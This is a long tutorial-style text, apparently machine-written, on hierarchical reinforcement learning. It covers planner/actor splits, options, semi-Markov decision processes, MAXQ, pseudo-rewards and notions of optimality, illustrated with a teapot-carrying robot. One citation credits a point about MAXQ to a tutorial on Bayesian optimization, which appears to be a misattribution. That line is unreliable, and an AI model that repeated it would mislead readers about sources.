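# Hierarchical reinforcement learning with a high-level planner and a low-level actor: the formal framework and its assumptions

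## Planning and acting as separate decision problems

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an agent that learns from reward makes decisions on two or more levels. An upper level picks an intermediate goal, and a lower level picks movements that might reach it. Suppose someone tells a household robot to move a teapot from the stove to a shelf. The robot's motors need new commands many times a second, but the natural plan is simply to grasp the teapot, carry it to the shelf and release it. *From Words to Actions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical study of agents that use language models to plan, uses the same example but makes lifting a separate step.

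### States, actions and what the robot can see

Without any levels, the robot faces a single decision problem. The *state* $s$ covers everything about the kitchen that bears on what happens next, such as the position of the teapot and the firmness of the grip. An *action* $a$ is whatever the robot can do in one time step, for instance closing its gripper by a millimetre. Grippers slip, so an action leads to a given next state $s'$ only with some *transition probability* $T(s,a,s')$. The *reward* $R(s,a)$ is a number that the designer attaches to taking an action in a state: say 1 for setting the pot down on the shelf, −10 for dropping it and 0 for everything else. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, combine these into a Markov decision process, or MDP:

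$$\text{MDP} = (S, A, T, R),$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions. "Markov" names an assumption, that the next state and the expected reward depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. If the state records how firmly the gripper holds the teapot, then how it came to hold it makes no difference to whether the pot slips. An MDP also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in.

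A *policy* $\pi$ gives an action for every state, or a probability for every action. Its *value* is the total reward the agent can expect from following it, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \mid s_0 = s, \pi\right] = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V^{\pi}(s').$$

For a policy that picks one action per state, the right-hand form is a Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In each state, an optimal policy picks the action that maximizes this sum, assuming that all later choices are also optimal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that lies 100 steps away counts for about 0.37. A robot that issues 200 commands a second takes 1,000 steps in five seconds of carrying, so a reward of 1 at the end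 counts for about 0.00004. Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 reduces the discounting, but the learner must still trace the reward back through all those steps.

The alternative to discounting is a *horizon*, a fixed number of steps after which the episode ends. The best policy then depends on the time left. A robot with a poor grip on a pot should put it down and grasp it again if a thousand steps remain, but should probably head for the shelf if only ten remain. With a discount and no horizon, the expected future from a given state is the same at every step, so one unchanging policy can be optimal.

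Real robots do not see states. They see camera images, and a camera may return the same image of a full teapot as of an empty one. Kaelbling and colleagues add two items to the MDP to get a partially observable one, or POMDP:

$$\text{POMDP} = (S, A, T, R, \Omega, O).$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The teapot's weight is part of the state, but it can't be determined from any single image.

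A policy that maps the latest image to an action has to treat the full pot and the empty pot alike. Kaelbling and colleagues make the point with a robot in an office building that does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same, and note that such policies tend to get trapped in loops. Some randomness helps a little. To act well the robot needs memory, because having filled the pot two minutes ago settles what the camera cannot. The policy therefore takes the whole history as its input:

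$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, o_t).$$

The agent's history keeps growing, so a *belief* replaces it with something more compact, a probability $b(s)$ for each possible state, which the agent revises by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. If the agent computes the belief correctly, which requires the right $T$ and $O$, no further detail about the past would improve its decisions. The most likely state alone is not enough, because the best action can depend on how confident the agent is. A robot that is 55% sure the pot is empty has reason to nudge it first, but at 99% it can just lift. A POMDP has no separate category for information-gathering actions like the nudge, since nearly every action both changes the world and reveals something about it.

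### What the split separates

A hierarchical agent divides its policy in two. The **planner** chooses a **subgoal** $g$, an instruction such as "grasp the teapot", and the **actor** chooses primitive actions in pursuit of it:

$$g \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \text{history}, \text{task}), \qquad a \sim \mu(\cdot \mid s, g).$$

A subgoal is a single action for the planner, but the actor may need several hundred motor commands to carry it out, and may fail. If the subgoal is to move a teapot, where the teapot ends up depends on both the kitchen and the actor's skill. In the model that He and colleagues analyse, the planner faces a POMDP because it receives only a verbal description of the scene, while the actor faces an MDP.

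The two levels can differ in information, objective and training, but they most often differ in time scale. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that pair a vision-language model as planner with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and an instruction into motor commands. The planner's instruction stays fixed for many steps until a stopping rule fires, mainly because each call to the planner takes a lot of computation. When the rule is a simple timer, the paper recommends calling the planner about every four to eight seconds.

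The clearest example of levels with different information and objectives is an early design in Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, which consists of managers and sub-managers. Under information hiding, a manager knows the world only in as much detail as its own choices require, and a sub-manager never learns what larger task its manager is working on. Under reward hiding, a sub-manager earns reward for doing what its manager asked, whether or not that helped. If an actor is told to grasp the teapot but accidentally knocks it onto the shelf, it earns nothing, even if the manager ultimately wanted the teapot there. If it grasps the teapot as ordered, it earns its full reward even if the order was a mistake. Reward hiding lets the lower level become competent long before the agent as a whole first succeeds.

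Many systems separate only some of these things. Figure AI's *Helix*, a controller for humanoid robots, has a slow network and a fast one that issues commands at 200 hertz. It separates only the time scale. Both networks receive the same images and robot state, and Figure AI trains them together on one loss, with the error signal passing from the fast network back to the slow one through the vector that connects them. The agents that He and colleagues consider are close to the opposite, because the planner learned to predict the next word in documents and the actor learned its skills elsewhere, often for a different objective.

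Training the planner and actor separately can hurt performance, because the actor must follow instructions from a planner it never trained with. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned one vision-language-action model on a single instruction, then used it with its planner again. The success rate on three multi-step tasks fell from 73.3% to 32.0%, because the actor had become less responsive to other instructions.

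The levels need not be separate modules. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out that a single neural network can hold a hierarchy implicitly in its parameters. They define hierarchical reinforcement learning by the learning algorithm rather than the architecture.

### From feudal managers to language models

Dayan and Hinton tested their scheme in 1993 on a maze of 32 by 32 squares. Each manager governed a block of the maze and could order a move north, south, east or west, or a search within the block. They compared it with Q-learning, a standard flat method that estimates the value of each action in each state. The feudal system was slower at first, because its lower levels wasted moves before they learned to carry out orders, and then it became much faster. The same thing happened when Dayan and Hinton moved the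 goal. They had done little to tune either learner, so the size of the gap means little. They also identified a lasting difficulty with the approach. A manager's coarse view leaves out details that affect what happens next, so its problem may no longer be Markov and may be insoluble at that level of detail.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, Parr and Russell had the designer write part of the policy as a program. Some states of the program execute an action or call another program, while "choice states" leave the decision to be learned. For the teapot, the program might fix the order of grasping, carrying and releasing but leave the grip and the route to be learned. Parr and Russell proved that the open choices form a decision process of their own, whose best policy is the best one consistent with the program. On a navigation problem with about 3,600 states, Q-learning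 needed 9,000,000 iterations to reach the performance that their version reached after 270,000. They note that the speedup reflects the knowledge that went into the program.

The most widely used formalism is the options framework, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An *option* is a policy together with the states where it may start and a rule for when it stops. It represents a course of action that lasts for a variable time, which an ordinary MDP has no way to do. Their examples range from muscle twitches to travelling to a distant city. Around the same time, Dietterich, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, defined each subtask by a stopping condition and a local reward, and left the agent to learn the policy. Dietterich compares the methods mainly by what the programmer must supply, which is complete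 policies for the subtasks with options in their simple form, partial policies with Parr and Russell's machines, and a guess at how desirable each possible end state of a subtask is with MAXQ. In all three, a person supplies the hierarchy, whereas much of the later work tries to have the agent discover it from experience.

Language models offered another source of plans, since much text describes how to break household jobs into steps. According to *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025), early work by Huang and colleagues showed that prompting alone could yield correct plans. But a sensible plan may be useless to a particular robot in a particular room. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), which introduced the SayCan system, addressed this by multiplying two scores for each candidate subgoal. The first comes from the language model and measures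 how well the subgoal fits the task. The second comes from the value function of the matching skill and measures how feasible the subgoal is from the current state. "Grasp the teapot" gets a high first score but a low second one if the teapot is in another room.

*Collaborating with language models for embodied reasoning* (2023) added a third component, a Reporter that observes the environment and feeds information back to the planner, and called the arrangement Planner-Actor-Reporter. Jianliang He and colleagues formalized it mathematically in 2024. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the action model is a tool that the planning model calls with plain-language instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model can also reason before it moves, so it does some of the planning itself.

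As of November 2026, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists about a dozen families of models for the upper level and cautions that their value must be shown in whole systems. The number of levels is not settled either. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe a common humanoid design with three levels: a vision-language model, a vision-language-action model and a whole-body controller. They removed the vision-language-action model and let GPT Astra call a library of skills directly. In a kitchen new to the system, their robot tidied up and fetched medicine from a drawer. The drawer was out of view, so the robot located it from stored images, which an agent acting only on its latest image could not have done.

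### What hierarchy is supposed to buy

Klissarov and colleagues group the claimed benefits of hierarchy under three difficulties of learning from reward, then add two more benefits. Exploration improves because an agent that commits to "carry the pot to the shelf" reaches new states, while one that tries random motor commands mostly stays near where it started. Credit assignment gets easier when a broken teapot could be the result of three decisions instead of thousands. Skills transfer, so a robot that can grasp a teapot can use that skill when learning to grasp a kettle. Planning also improves, because a model of whole subgoals covers the same stretch of time in fewer predictions, so errors accumulate less. Finally, hierarchy helps interpretability because a person can read a list of subgoals and object to one of them, which is hardly possible with a list of joint torques.

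Hierarchy does not raise the best achievable reward in an MDP, because some optimal policy always uses only primitive actions. A fixed set of skills can exclude that policy. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle, which a ready-made door-opening skill may not include. Hierarchy mostly gives up some performance to reduce the data or computation needed, and finding a good hierarchy can take more of both than solving the task without one.

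Adding a planner can greatly improve performance when the actor's ability is limited. Hu and colleagues tested the same vision-language-action model alone, with a simple planner, and with the best planner set-up they found, on five short and five long simulated tasks with 200 trials each. On short tasks, the success rate was 69.6% both alone and with the simple planner, and 78.2% with the best set-up. On long tasks, it was 25.3% alone, 40.6% with the simple planner, and 67.1% with the best set-up. The best set-up used contact information from the simulator that a real robot would lack. On a real robot without this information, the three versions correctly placed 3, 9 and 12 of 15 fruits, respectively. Hu and colleagues add that a perfect actor would make the planner almost pointless, since the actor could carry out the original instruction unaided.

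## Subgoals as actions that take time

In robot experiments, Hu and colleagues showed that how much a planner helps depends on the actor that carries out its instructions. Writing this dependence as equations requires treating "grasp the teapot" like any other action, with a probability for each state that may follow. But while a primitive action always lasts one time step, a grasp may take one attempt or several, and it may end with the teapot on the floor.

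### Options

Sutton and colleagues write an option's start set, policy and stopping rule as $o = (I, \mu, \beta)$. While the option runs, $\mu(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking primitive action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option ends on arrival in state $s$. In one of their examples, opening a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. The option stops when the door is open, and the start set contains only states with a door. For the teapot, the start set could be all states with an empty gripper and the pot within reach. The stopping rule $\beta$ would be 1 once the gripper holds the pot or the pot has fallen, and 0 otherwise.

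At each step of the option, the policy picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and the stopping rule determines whether the option continues. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), an option lasts for a random number of steps, at least one, and the end of the episode cuts off any option still running. A primitive action is also an option, one that always picks the same action and always stops after one step. A planner can therefore choose from a single list that includes both "grasp the teapot" and "close the gripper by a millimetre".

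A stopping rule that depends only on the current state cannot enforce a limit of three attempts, because a robot that has failed twice to grasp the pot may be in exactly the same state as one that has not yet tried. Sutton and colleagues allow for such limits with *semi-Markov* options, whose policy and stopping rule may depend on everything since the option began but on nothing before that. Klissarov and colleagues mention an alternative that needs no memory, which is to stop with a constant probability at every step, set so that the expected duration matches the time limit.

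Under **call-and-return execution**, the planner chooses a new option only when the current one has ended. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate the end of the subtask, which sets the period over which the actor's reward counts, from the moment when the planner can choose again. They also study execution in which the planner decides at every step while the subtask keeps its own boundary. Call-and-return can lose reward when a better subgoal appears before the current option ends, but the derivation below assumes it.

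### Policies that take a goal as input

Much of the later work replaces the library of separate options with one network that takes the goal as an input, $\mu(a \mid s, g)$. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) builds on earlier work by Schaul and colleagues and gives each goal a yes-or-no test, $f_g(s)$. The actor receives a reward of $-1$ for every step on which the test fails. In the paper's robot-arm tasks, the goal is a target position for a box or a puck, and the test checks whether the object is within a set distance of that position.

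The goal affects which actions the actor takes but not what those actions do. A failed attempt at one goal is therefore a valid record of success at another. For example, a push that leaves a box short of its target still shows how to get the box to where it stopped. Andrychowicz and colleagues relabelled past attempts with goals that those attempts had reached. They tested this on a toy problem where the agent turns one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. A standard deep Q-learning agent solved this for strings of up to 13 bits, and with relabelling it easily solved it for up to 50.

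A policy of this kind becomes a family of options, one per goal, as soon as it has a start set and a stopping rule. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the simplest choice, which is to let every option start anywhere and stop when it reaches its goal:

$$o_g = \bigl(S,\; \mu(\cdot \mid \cdot, g),\; f_g\bigr).$$

Conversely, one can give the network a label for the option instead of a goal. Klissarov and colleagues list forms this label takes in the literature, including a number, a vector, a goal state, a piece of code and a sentence. The label need not describe an end state. For example, "stir the soup for a minute" is a valid option, even though one cannot tell from the current state of the soup whether the minute is up.

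The two formalisms also handle failure differently. If the pot smashes, the test "gripper holds pot" will never pass, so the converted option runs until the episode ends unless someone adds a failure condition or a time limit. The converted option also has no meaningful start set, so the planner can call for a grasp while the pot is in another room. A designer who writes options by hand has to think about both when an option should stop after a failure and where it can start.

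In practice, many goal-conditioned hierarchies let the planner reconsider the subgoal at every time step, so the subgoal is no longer an action that takes time. Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026), in *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, point out that methods that learn from a fixed dataset usually do this, which spares the designer from specifying a stopping rule. Separating the planner from the actor still helps, because the actor aims at something nearby, and learning signals for distant goals can be uninformative or misleading. Wibault and colleagues favour subgoals relative to the agent, such as "the corner directly ahead" instead of "corner A", so that practice at one corner counts towards all the others.

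### From the actor's steps to the planner's transitions

Suppose the planner issues subgoal $g$ in state $s$ and waits. One thing that could happen is a particular path $s = s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_k = s'$, at the end of which the option stops. For a stopping rule that looks only at the current state, the probability of this path is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \mu(a_i \mid s_i, g)\, T(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}) \;\times\; \prod_{i=1}^{k-1} \bigl(1 - \beta_g(s_i)\bigr) \;\times\; \beta_g(s_k).$$

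The first product covers the actor's choices and the world's responses to them. The second is the probability that the option did not stop earlier, and the last factor is the probability that it stops now. Adding up all paths of length $k$ from $s$ to $s'$ gives $P(s', k \mid s, g)$, the joint probability of the end state and the duration. Adding up the durations as well gives the **high-level transition model**:

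$$P(s' \mid s, g) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} P(s', k \mid s, g).$$

*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) defines the same quantity in words, as the probability of reaching $s'$ upon termination. The intermediate states and actions do not appear in the result, although every term of the sum depends on the actor's policy $\mu$.

With discounting, the duration matters as well as the end state, so Sutton and colleagues weight each duration inside the sum:

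$$F_\gamma(s' \mid s, g) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k P(s', k \mid s, g).$$

These weights add up to less than 1, and the longer the option takes, the larger the shortfall. Let $R_\gamma(s,g)$ be the expected discounted reward that the agent collects while the option runs. The best value the planner can achieve with the available subgoals then satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{g} \Bigl[ R_\gamma(s,g) + \sum_{s'} F_\gamma(s' \mid s, g)\, V(s') \Bigr],$$

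where the maximum covers the subgoals that may start in $s$. This is the Bellman equation for an ordinary MDP except that $\gamma$ has moved inside the sum, since the amount of discounting now depends on what happens.

The equation belongs to a **semi-Markov decision process**, a decision problem in which each action has a joint distribution over the next state and the time it takes to get there. Sutton and colleagues show that any MDP with a fixed set of options, each run to its end, is such a process. The world is Markov, and an option's behaviour depends on nothing before its start, so the end state, duration and reward can depend only on the option and the state where it began. The process is called "semi-Markov" because the Markov property holds only at the moments when an option is chosen. When the robot's arm is halfway up, for example, the next motor command depends on whether the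 robot is picking the pot up or putting it down, and it may not be possible to tell which from the physical state.

Nobody has to list the paths one by one. For the same kind of stopping rule, the discounted model satisfies a recursion of its own:

$$F_\gamma(x \mid s, g) = \gamma \sum_a \mu(a \mid s, g) \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \Bigl[ \beta_g(s')\,\mathbf{1}\{s' = x\} + \bigl(1 - \beta_g(s')\bigr) F_\gamma(x \mid s', g) \Bigr].$$

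After one step, the option either has stopped, in $x$ or another state, or continues from $s'$ as if it had started there. If the option has a time limit, this recursion applies only when the state includes the number of elapsed steps.

For example, each attempt to grasp the teapot could count as one time step. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, drops the pot with probability 0.1, and otherwise leaves the pot where it was. The actor gives up after three attempts.

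| Attempt | Probability of getting this far | Held | Dropped | Discount at $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.016 | 0.729 |
| Total | | 0.78 | 0.156 | |

A timeout has the remaining probability, $0.4^3 = 0.064$. The discounted weight on success is $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.81 \times 0.2 + 0.729 \times 0.08 \approx 0.670$. The corresponding weights are about 0.134 for a drop and 0.047 for a timeout. Discounting reduces the weight on timeouts by 27%, because they always use all three attempts, but reduces the weight on success by only 14%, because most successes come early. The planner therefore needs the joint distribution of outcome and duration. With only the end probabilities and the average duration of 1.56 attempts, it would discount every outcome by the same factor.

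The outcome probabilities depend on the stopping rule as much as on the actor's skill. Under a memoryless rule, the actor has no three-attempt limit but has a one-in-three chance of giving up after each inconclusive attempt. The probabilities are then 0.682 held, 0.136 dropped and 0.182 given up, so the actor gives up nearly three times as often as it does with the limit. The two rules would have the same expected duration only if giving up were the sole way for the grasp to end.

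He and colleagues use a simpler rule, under which the actor stops after a fixed number of steps $H_a$ whether or not it has achieved the subgoal. Every path then has the same length and the stopping terms vanish:

$$P(s' \mid s, g) = \Pr\bigl(s_{H_a} = s' \mid s_0 = s,\; a_i \sim \mu(\cdot \mid s_i, g),\; s_{i+1} \sim T(s_i, a_i, \cdot)\bigr).$$

If there is a discount, it is always $\gamma^{H_a}$, so the planner again faces an ordinary decision process with larger steps. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) makes the same choice. The drawback is that an actor that finishes early has to wait. In a fixed slot of three attempts, the grasp still ends with the pot held 78% of the time, provided nothing changes during the wait, but the discounted weight on success falls from 0.670 to $0.78 \times 0.729 \approx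 0.569$.

With such a model, the planner can skip the individual steps in between. Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this on a grid of four rooms, where each move goes in the wrong direction a third of the time and the goal is one of the doorways. When they computed values from single moves, correct values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round of computation. When they used options that each lead to a doorway of the current room, the first round gave accurate values for the rooms next to the goal, and the second gave them for the whole grid.

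### The actor is part of the planner's world

Precup, Sutton and Singh (1997) write in *Planning with Closed-Loop Macro Actions* that primitive actions last one step and "can be modeled independently of the learning agent". For example, how far a joint turns under a given torque doesn't depend on the robot's policy. The high-level model, however, depends on the actor's policy $\mu$. In that model, "grasping drops the pot 15.6% of the time" is the same kind of fact as "pots fall when released", although the first results from the actor's training and the second from gravity. Both fixed-duration models include this dependence in their notation. Jonsson and colleagues attach the subtask policies to the planner's transitions and rewards as a superscript, and He and colleagues index the transitions by the pair $z = (T, \mu)$.

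Replacing the actor therefore changes the planner's problem, even if the kitchen, the task and the list of subgoals stay the same. Suppose a more cautious actor succeeds on each attempt with probability 0.3 and drops the pot with probability 0.01. After at most three attempts, it holds the pot 65% of the time, has dropped it 2% of the time and has timed out 33% of the time. If a held pot is worth 10 to the planner, a dropped one −20 and a timeout 0, then with the discount of 0.9, ordering a grasp is worth about 4.0 with the first actor and 5.1 with the cautious one. If the planner can instead ask a person to hand over the pot, and that is worth 4.5, it should ask when it has the first actor and order a grasp when it has the cautious one, even though the cautious actor succeeds less often.

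Even a full list of successes, drops and timeouts can omit details that affect the next subgoal, because the end state includes everything else about the kitchen. Two actors might succeed, drop the pot and time out equally often, but one holds the pot by the handle and the other around the body. If the next subgoal is to pour the tea, only the first grip is a good starting point.

Language-model agents show the same dependence. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), a model first declares the kind of plan it will follow, such as a fixed sequence or a search. A general-purpose executor preserved the declared structure in only 22–45% of runs across three benchmarks, and it failed more often on longer plans. Executors built for each kind of plan enforced the structure. The percentages measure whether the plan's structure was preserved, not whether the task succeeded. But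 when a planner relies on its steps happening in order, the effects of its plan depend heavily on the executor.

*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) paired GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner and executor on web tasks. Mixed pairs generally did better than one model in both roles. This could just mean that one model plans best and another executes best, in which case each could be chosen separately. The results for different plan formats are stronger evidence that a plan's quality depends partly on which model reads it. Plans written as pseudocode gave one of the highest scores when Gemini filled both roles, while the paper suggests that GPT-style models make better use of descriptive prose. The three models date from 2025, so the rankings may no longer hold.

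A planner with a new actor needs a new transition model, and how hard it is to get one depends on the option. If the option has memory, such as a count of attempts, Sutton and colleagues know of only one general method, running it to the end many times from each state and averaging the results. If the option has no memory, the recursion above lets the agent learn from every step, including steps it took while following another option that would have chosen the same action. Learning from every step was significantly faster in their four-room grid. If the actor is still learning, the earlier data goes out of date.

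### Ideas that resemble options

Classical planners often store a sequence of actions under one name, called a macro-operator. If the pot slips a centimetre while the gripper is closing, a stored sequence keeps closing the gripper where the handle used to be. An option's policy takes the new state as input, so it can move the gripper after the pot. Fixed sequences are a special case of options. Sutton and colleagues construct them by stringing primitive actions together.

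**State abstraction.** An option groups time steps without changing the states, while state abstraction groups states. Suppose the planner's description "pot in hand" covers both full and empty pots, and carrying succeeds 95% of the time with an empty pot and 60% with a full one. No single success probability for "carry" is correct, because the right figure depends on how often the pot is full, which may depend on what the planner did earlier. A model over the original states includes both probabilities, so an agent that plans with correct option models is sure to achieve the value it planned for, as Sutton and colleagues note. Planning over merged states generally has no such guarantee. Many hierarchical agents use both kinds of abstraction, including Dayan and Hinton's managers, which have a coarse view of the maze.

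**Symbolic task networks** use hand-written rules to break a job into steps and give each step preconditions and effects. Klissarov and colleagues draw a similar parallel between options and a logic for proving programs correct, with the start set as precondition and the stopping rule as postcondition. In a classical network, the entry for "grasp" lists "pot held" as its effect and leaves out the 22% of grasps that end some other way, such as by timing out. The planner discovers the failure only when it checks the next step. An option model gives each ending a probability, so the planner can take the risk into account before it starts. Klissarov and colleagues also describe work by Konidaris and others that derives the symbols from a given set of options, after which an off-the-shelf planner can search through very long sequences. The symbols leave out exactly where within a symbolic state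 the agent will end up, which can make the resulting plans worse.

In a team of separate agents, one agent's transition model can depend on another agent's policy. If a second robot in the kitchen clears the shelf by a fixed routine, it is part of the first robot's environment, and the transition model covers it as long as the state records the routine's progress. But if the second robot clears the shelf only when it predicts that the first will bring a pot, the chance of finding a clear shelf depends on the first robot's whole policy. The first robot then has no fixed transition model to plan with until both policies are settled. A planner avoids this problem when the actor's policy is fixed, because the actor responds only to the state and the subgoal. One planner can even direct several such actors, since their subgoals together amount to one larger action, and He and colleagues include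 this extension. When planner and actor learn at the same time, however, each is a changing part of the other's environment, and the hierarchy behaves much more like a team.

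## Three meanings of an optimal hierarchical policy

Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a goal next door, and each step gives a reward of −1. Its planner has two subgoals, "leave the room" and "go to the goal". "Leave the room" ends only when the robot stops in a doorway, and stopping takes one step. Including that step, the robot takes 3 steps to leave by the near door and then 9 to reach the goal, or 5 steps to leave by the far door and then 3 to reach the goal. Dietterich used a similar maze to show that a policy can be optimal in one sense and poor in another.

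A **flat optimal** policy is the best of all policies, whether or not it fits the hierarchy. Here it drives through the far doorway without halting and takes 7 steps. A **hierarchically optimal** policy has the highest return of any policy consistent with the hierarchy. It has to halt in the doorway, so it takes 5 + 3 = 8 steps. In a **recursively optimal** policy, each subtask has the best policy for its own local reward, given the policies of the subtasks it calls. If the local reward for "leave the room" counts only the steps needed to get out, the actor picks the near door, and the robot takes 3 + 9 = 12 steps. In terms of return,

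$$V^{\text{rec}} = -12 \;\le\; V^{\text{hier}} = -8 \;\le\; V^{\text{flat}} = -7.$$

The planner can do nothing about the 12 steps, because "leave the room" is its only way out.

The middle value depends on what the designer has fixed. If the designer supplies one finished option that walks to the nearest door, no consistent policy can do better than 12. With a finished option for each door, the best is 8, and adding all the primitive actions brings it to 7. Sutton and colleagues proved that learning over a fixed set of options converges to the hierarchical optimum, and to the flat optimum if the set includes the primitive actions. Dietterich notes that when the primitive actions are included, it is hard to prove anything about how the options speed up learning, and they may even slow it down.

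### MAXQ and the case for recursive optimality

Dietterich's own method, MAXQ, settles for recursive optimality on purpose. It splits the value of a choice into what the agent earns while the chosen subtask runs and what it earns afterwards. When subtask $i$ calls subtask $a$ in state $s$,

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a).$$

Here $V(a,s)$ is the expected return while $a$ runs, and the *completion function* $C(i,s,a)$ is the expected discounted return from the end of $a$ to the end of $i$. $V(a,s)$ splits in the same way, down to the primitive actions. In Dietterich's main example, a taxi receives −1 per action and +20 for delivering a passenger. If the passenger is one square to the north and the delivery will take 8 actions after the pickup, the state's value is 10. MAXQ computes this value as the sum of four numbers: −1 for driving north, 0 for completing the drive, −1 for the pickup that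 completes the fetching, and 20 − 8 = 12 for completing the whole job.

The split lets the agent learn a subtask once and reuse it. The best route to a given square is the same with or without a passenger, so the agent can ignore the passenger when it stores values for driving. MAXQ needs this reduction in storage because it would otherwise store 14,000 values for the taxi problem, compared with 3,000 for flat Q-learning. A hierarchically optimal policy for "leave the room" would allow less of this reduction, because the choice of door would depend on where the goal is.

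Dietterich proved that the MAXQ-Q learning algorithm converges with probability 1 to a recursively optimal policy. Among other conditions, the agent must keep trying every action and must break ties in a fixed order. The tie rule matters because if both doors were 4 steps away, either would be optimal for the local reward, but the robot would take 13 steps through one and 7 through the other. Jonsson and colleagues address the same problem when both levels learn at once by assuming that all optimal policies for a subtask lead to the same distribution of end states. Their target, which they call the optimal hierarchical value function, is recursive optimality in Dietterich's terms, because each subtask has the best policy for its own reward.

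### A local reward that closes the gap

The journey takes 8 steps instead of 12 if the reward for leaving the room accounts for the steps that follow. Dietterich attaches a *pseudo-reward* to each state in which a subtask can end. Here the right values are −9 at the near door and −3 at the far one. The local totals are then −12 and −8, so the actor picks the far door.

From this starting point, any bonus of more than 2 for the far door is enough to produce the right choice. For the choice to be right from every point in the room, the bonus has to be 6, the difference between the two onward routes. The designer therefore needs to know the value of each end state under the best policy for the rest of the task. These values change if the goal moves, and learning them is a large part of what the agent was supposed to do.

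Pseudo-rewards must also affect only decisions within the subtask. If the planner counted them as real rewards, it would compare subgoals by rewards the designer invented. MAXQ-Q therefore learns two completion functions, one with the pseudo-reward for choosing actions within the subtask and one without it for the level above to use.

Dietterich describes an algorithm by Dean and Lin that learns the right values by guessing them, solving the hierarchy, and replacing the guesses with the resulting values. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the problem repeatedly may take as long as solving the flat problem. In practice, Dietterich gave successful endings a pseudo-reward of 0 and all others a fixed penalty, such as −100. Even this is easy to get wrong. Suppose "go to the goal" also counts going back through a door as a successful ending. In most of the second room,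 a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the first room, leaves it again, and repeats this forever.

Letting the planner choose the door is often simpler. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that a MAXQ designer can recover hierarchical optimality selectively by passing the relevant state features to a subtask as parameters. If the subgoal is "leave by door $d$", each version of the subtask needs only a reward for speed, and the planner picks the far door because it considers the whole task. However, the planner then has more subgoals to evaluate.

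### Interrupting a subgoal

No pseudo-reward can remove the eighth step, because the halt is part of the hierarchy. The planner can remove it by reconsidering its choice before the subgoal ends. When the robot reaches the far doorway, continuing with "leave the room" takes four more steps, one to halt and three to reach the goal. Switching immediately to "go to the goal" takes only three, provided that subgoal can start while the robot is moving.

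Let $Q(s,g)$ be the value of continuing with subgoal $g$ from state $s$, and $V(s)$ the value of letting the planner choose again. The classical rule is to interrupt whenever

$$Q(s,g) < V(s),$$

which in the doorway reads −4 < −3. Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent that follows this rule does at least as well from every state as one that runs each option to its end, and strictly better from any state where it has some chance of interrupting. Each interruption replaces a continuation with something worth more even if the agent never interrupts again, and later interruptions can only add to the gain. Sutton, Singh and colleagues, in *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, had robotics in mind, where engineers often have a set of working controllers and need to decide when to switch between them. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends the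 theorem to agents that maximize their average reward per step.

The theorem guarantees only that the new policy improves on the old one. A robot heading for the near door would also skip the halt and take 11 steps instead of 12, but it would still use the wrong door.

Interruption also requires values for states in the middle of a subgoal. Under call-and-return execution, the planner needs values only where a subgoal can start or end. Dietterich notes that if an agent can switch subgoals in any state, it has to learn values for all states at every level, which takes more exploration, computation and memory.

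Those values must also be correct. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the better option is worth 3/4 but an unlucky start sets its estimate to 0. The agent continues with the worse option because the estimates favour it, so it never collects the data that would correct them. The theorem does not apply to this case because it assumes exact values and a fixed planner.

A timer that cuts every subgoal short has no general guarantee either, because it fires whether or not switching is worthwhile. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) studies this with agents that take turns at machine-learning engineering. Each turn is an option made up of several experiments. The paper shows that the effect of capping the number of experiments per turn is the expected sum of the value of switching minus the value of continuing, taken over all the turns the cap cuts short. A cap of five experiments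 kept most of the observed gains, which was the reason for considering caps of five or fewer.

### Execution loss and policy loss

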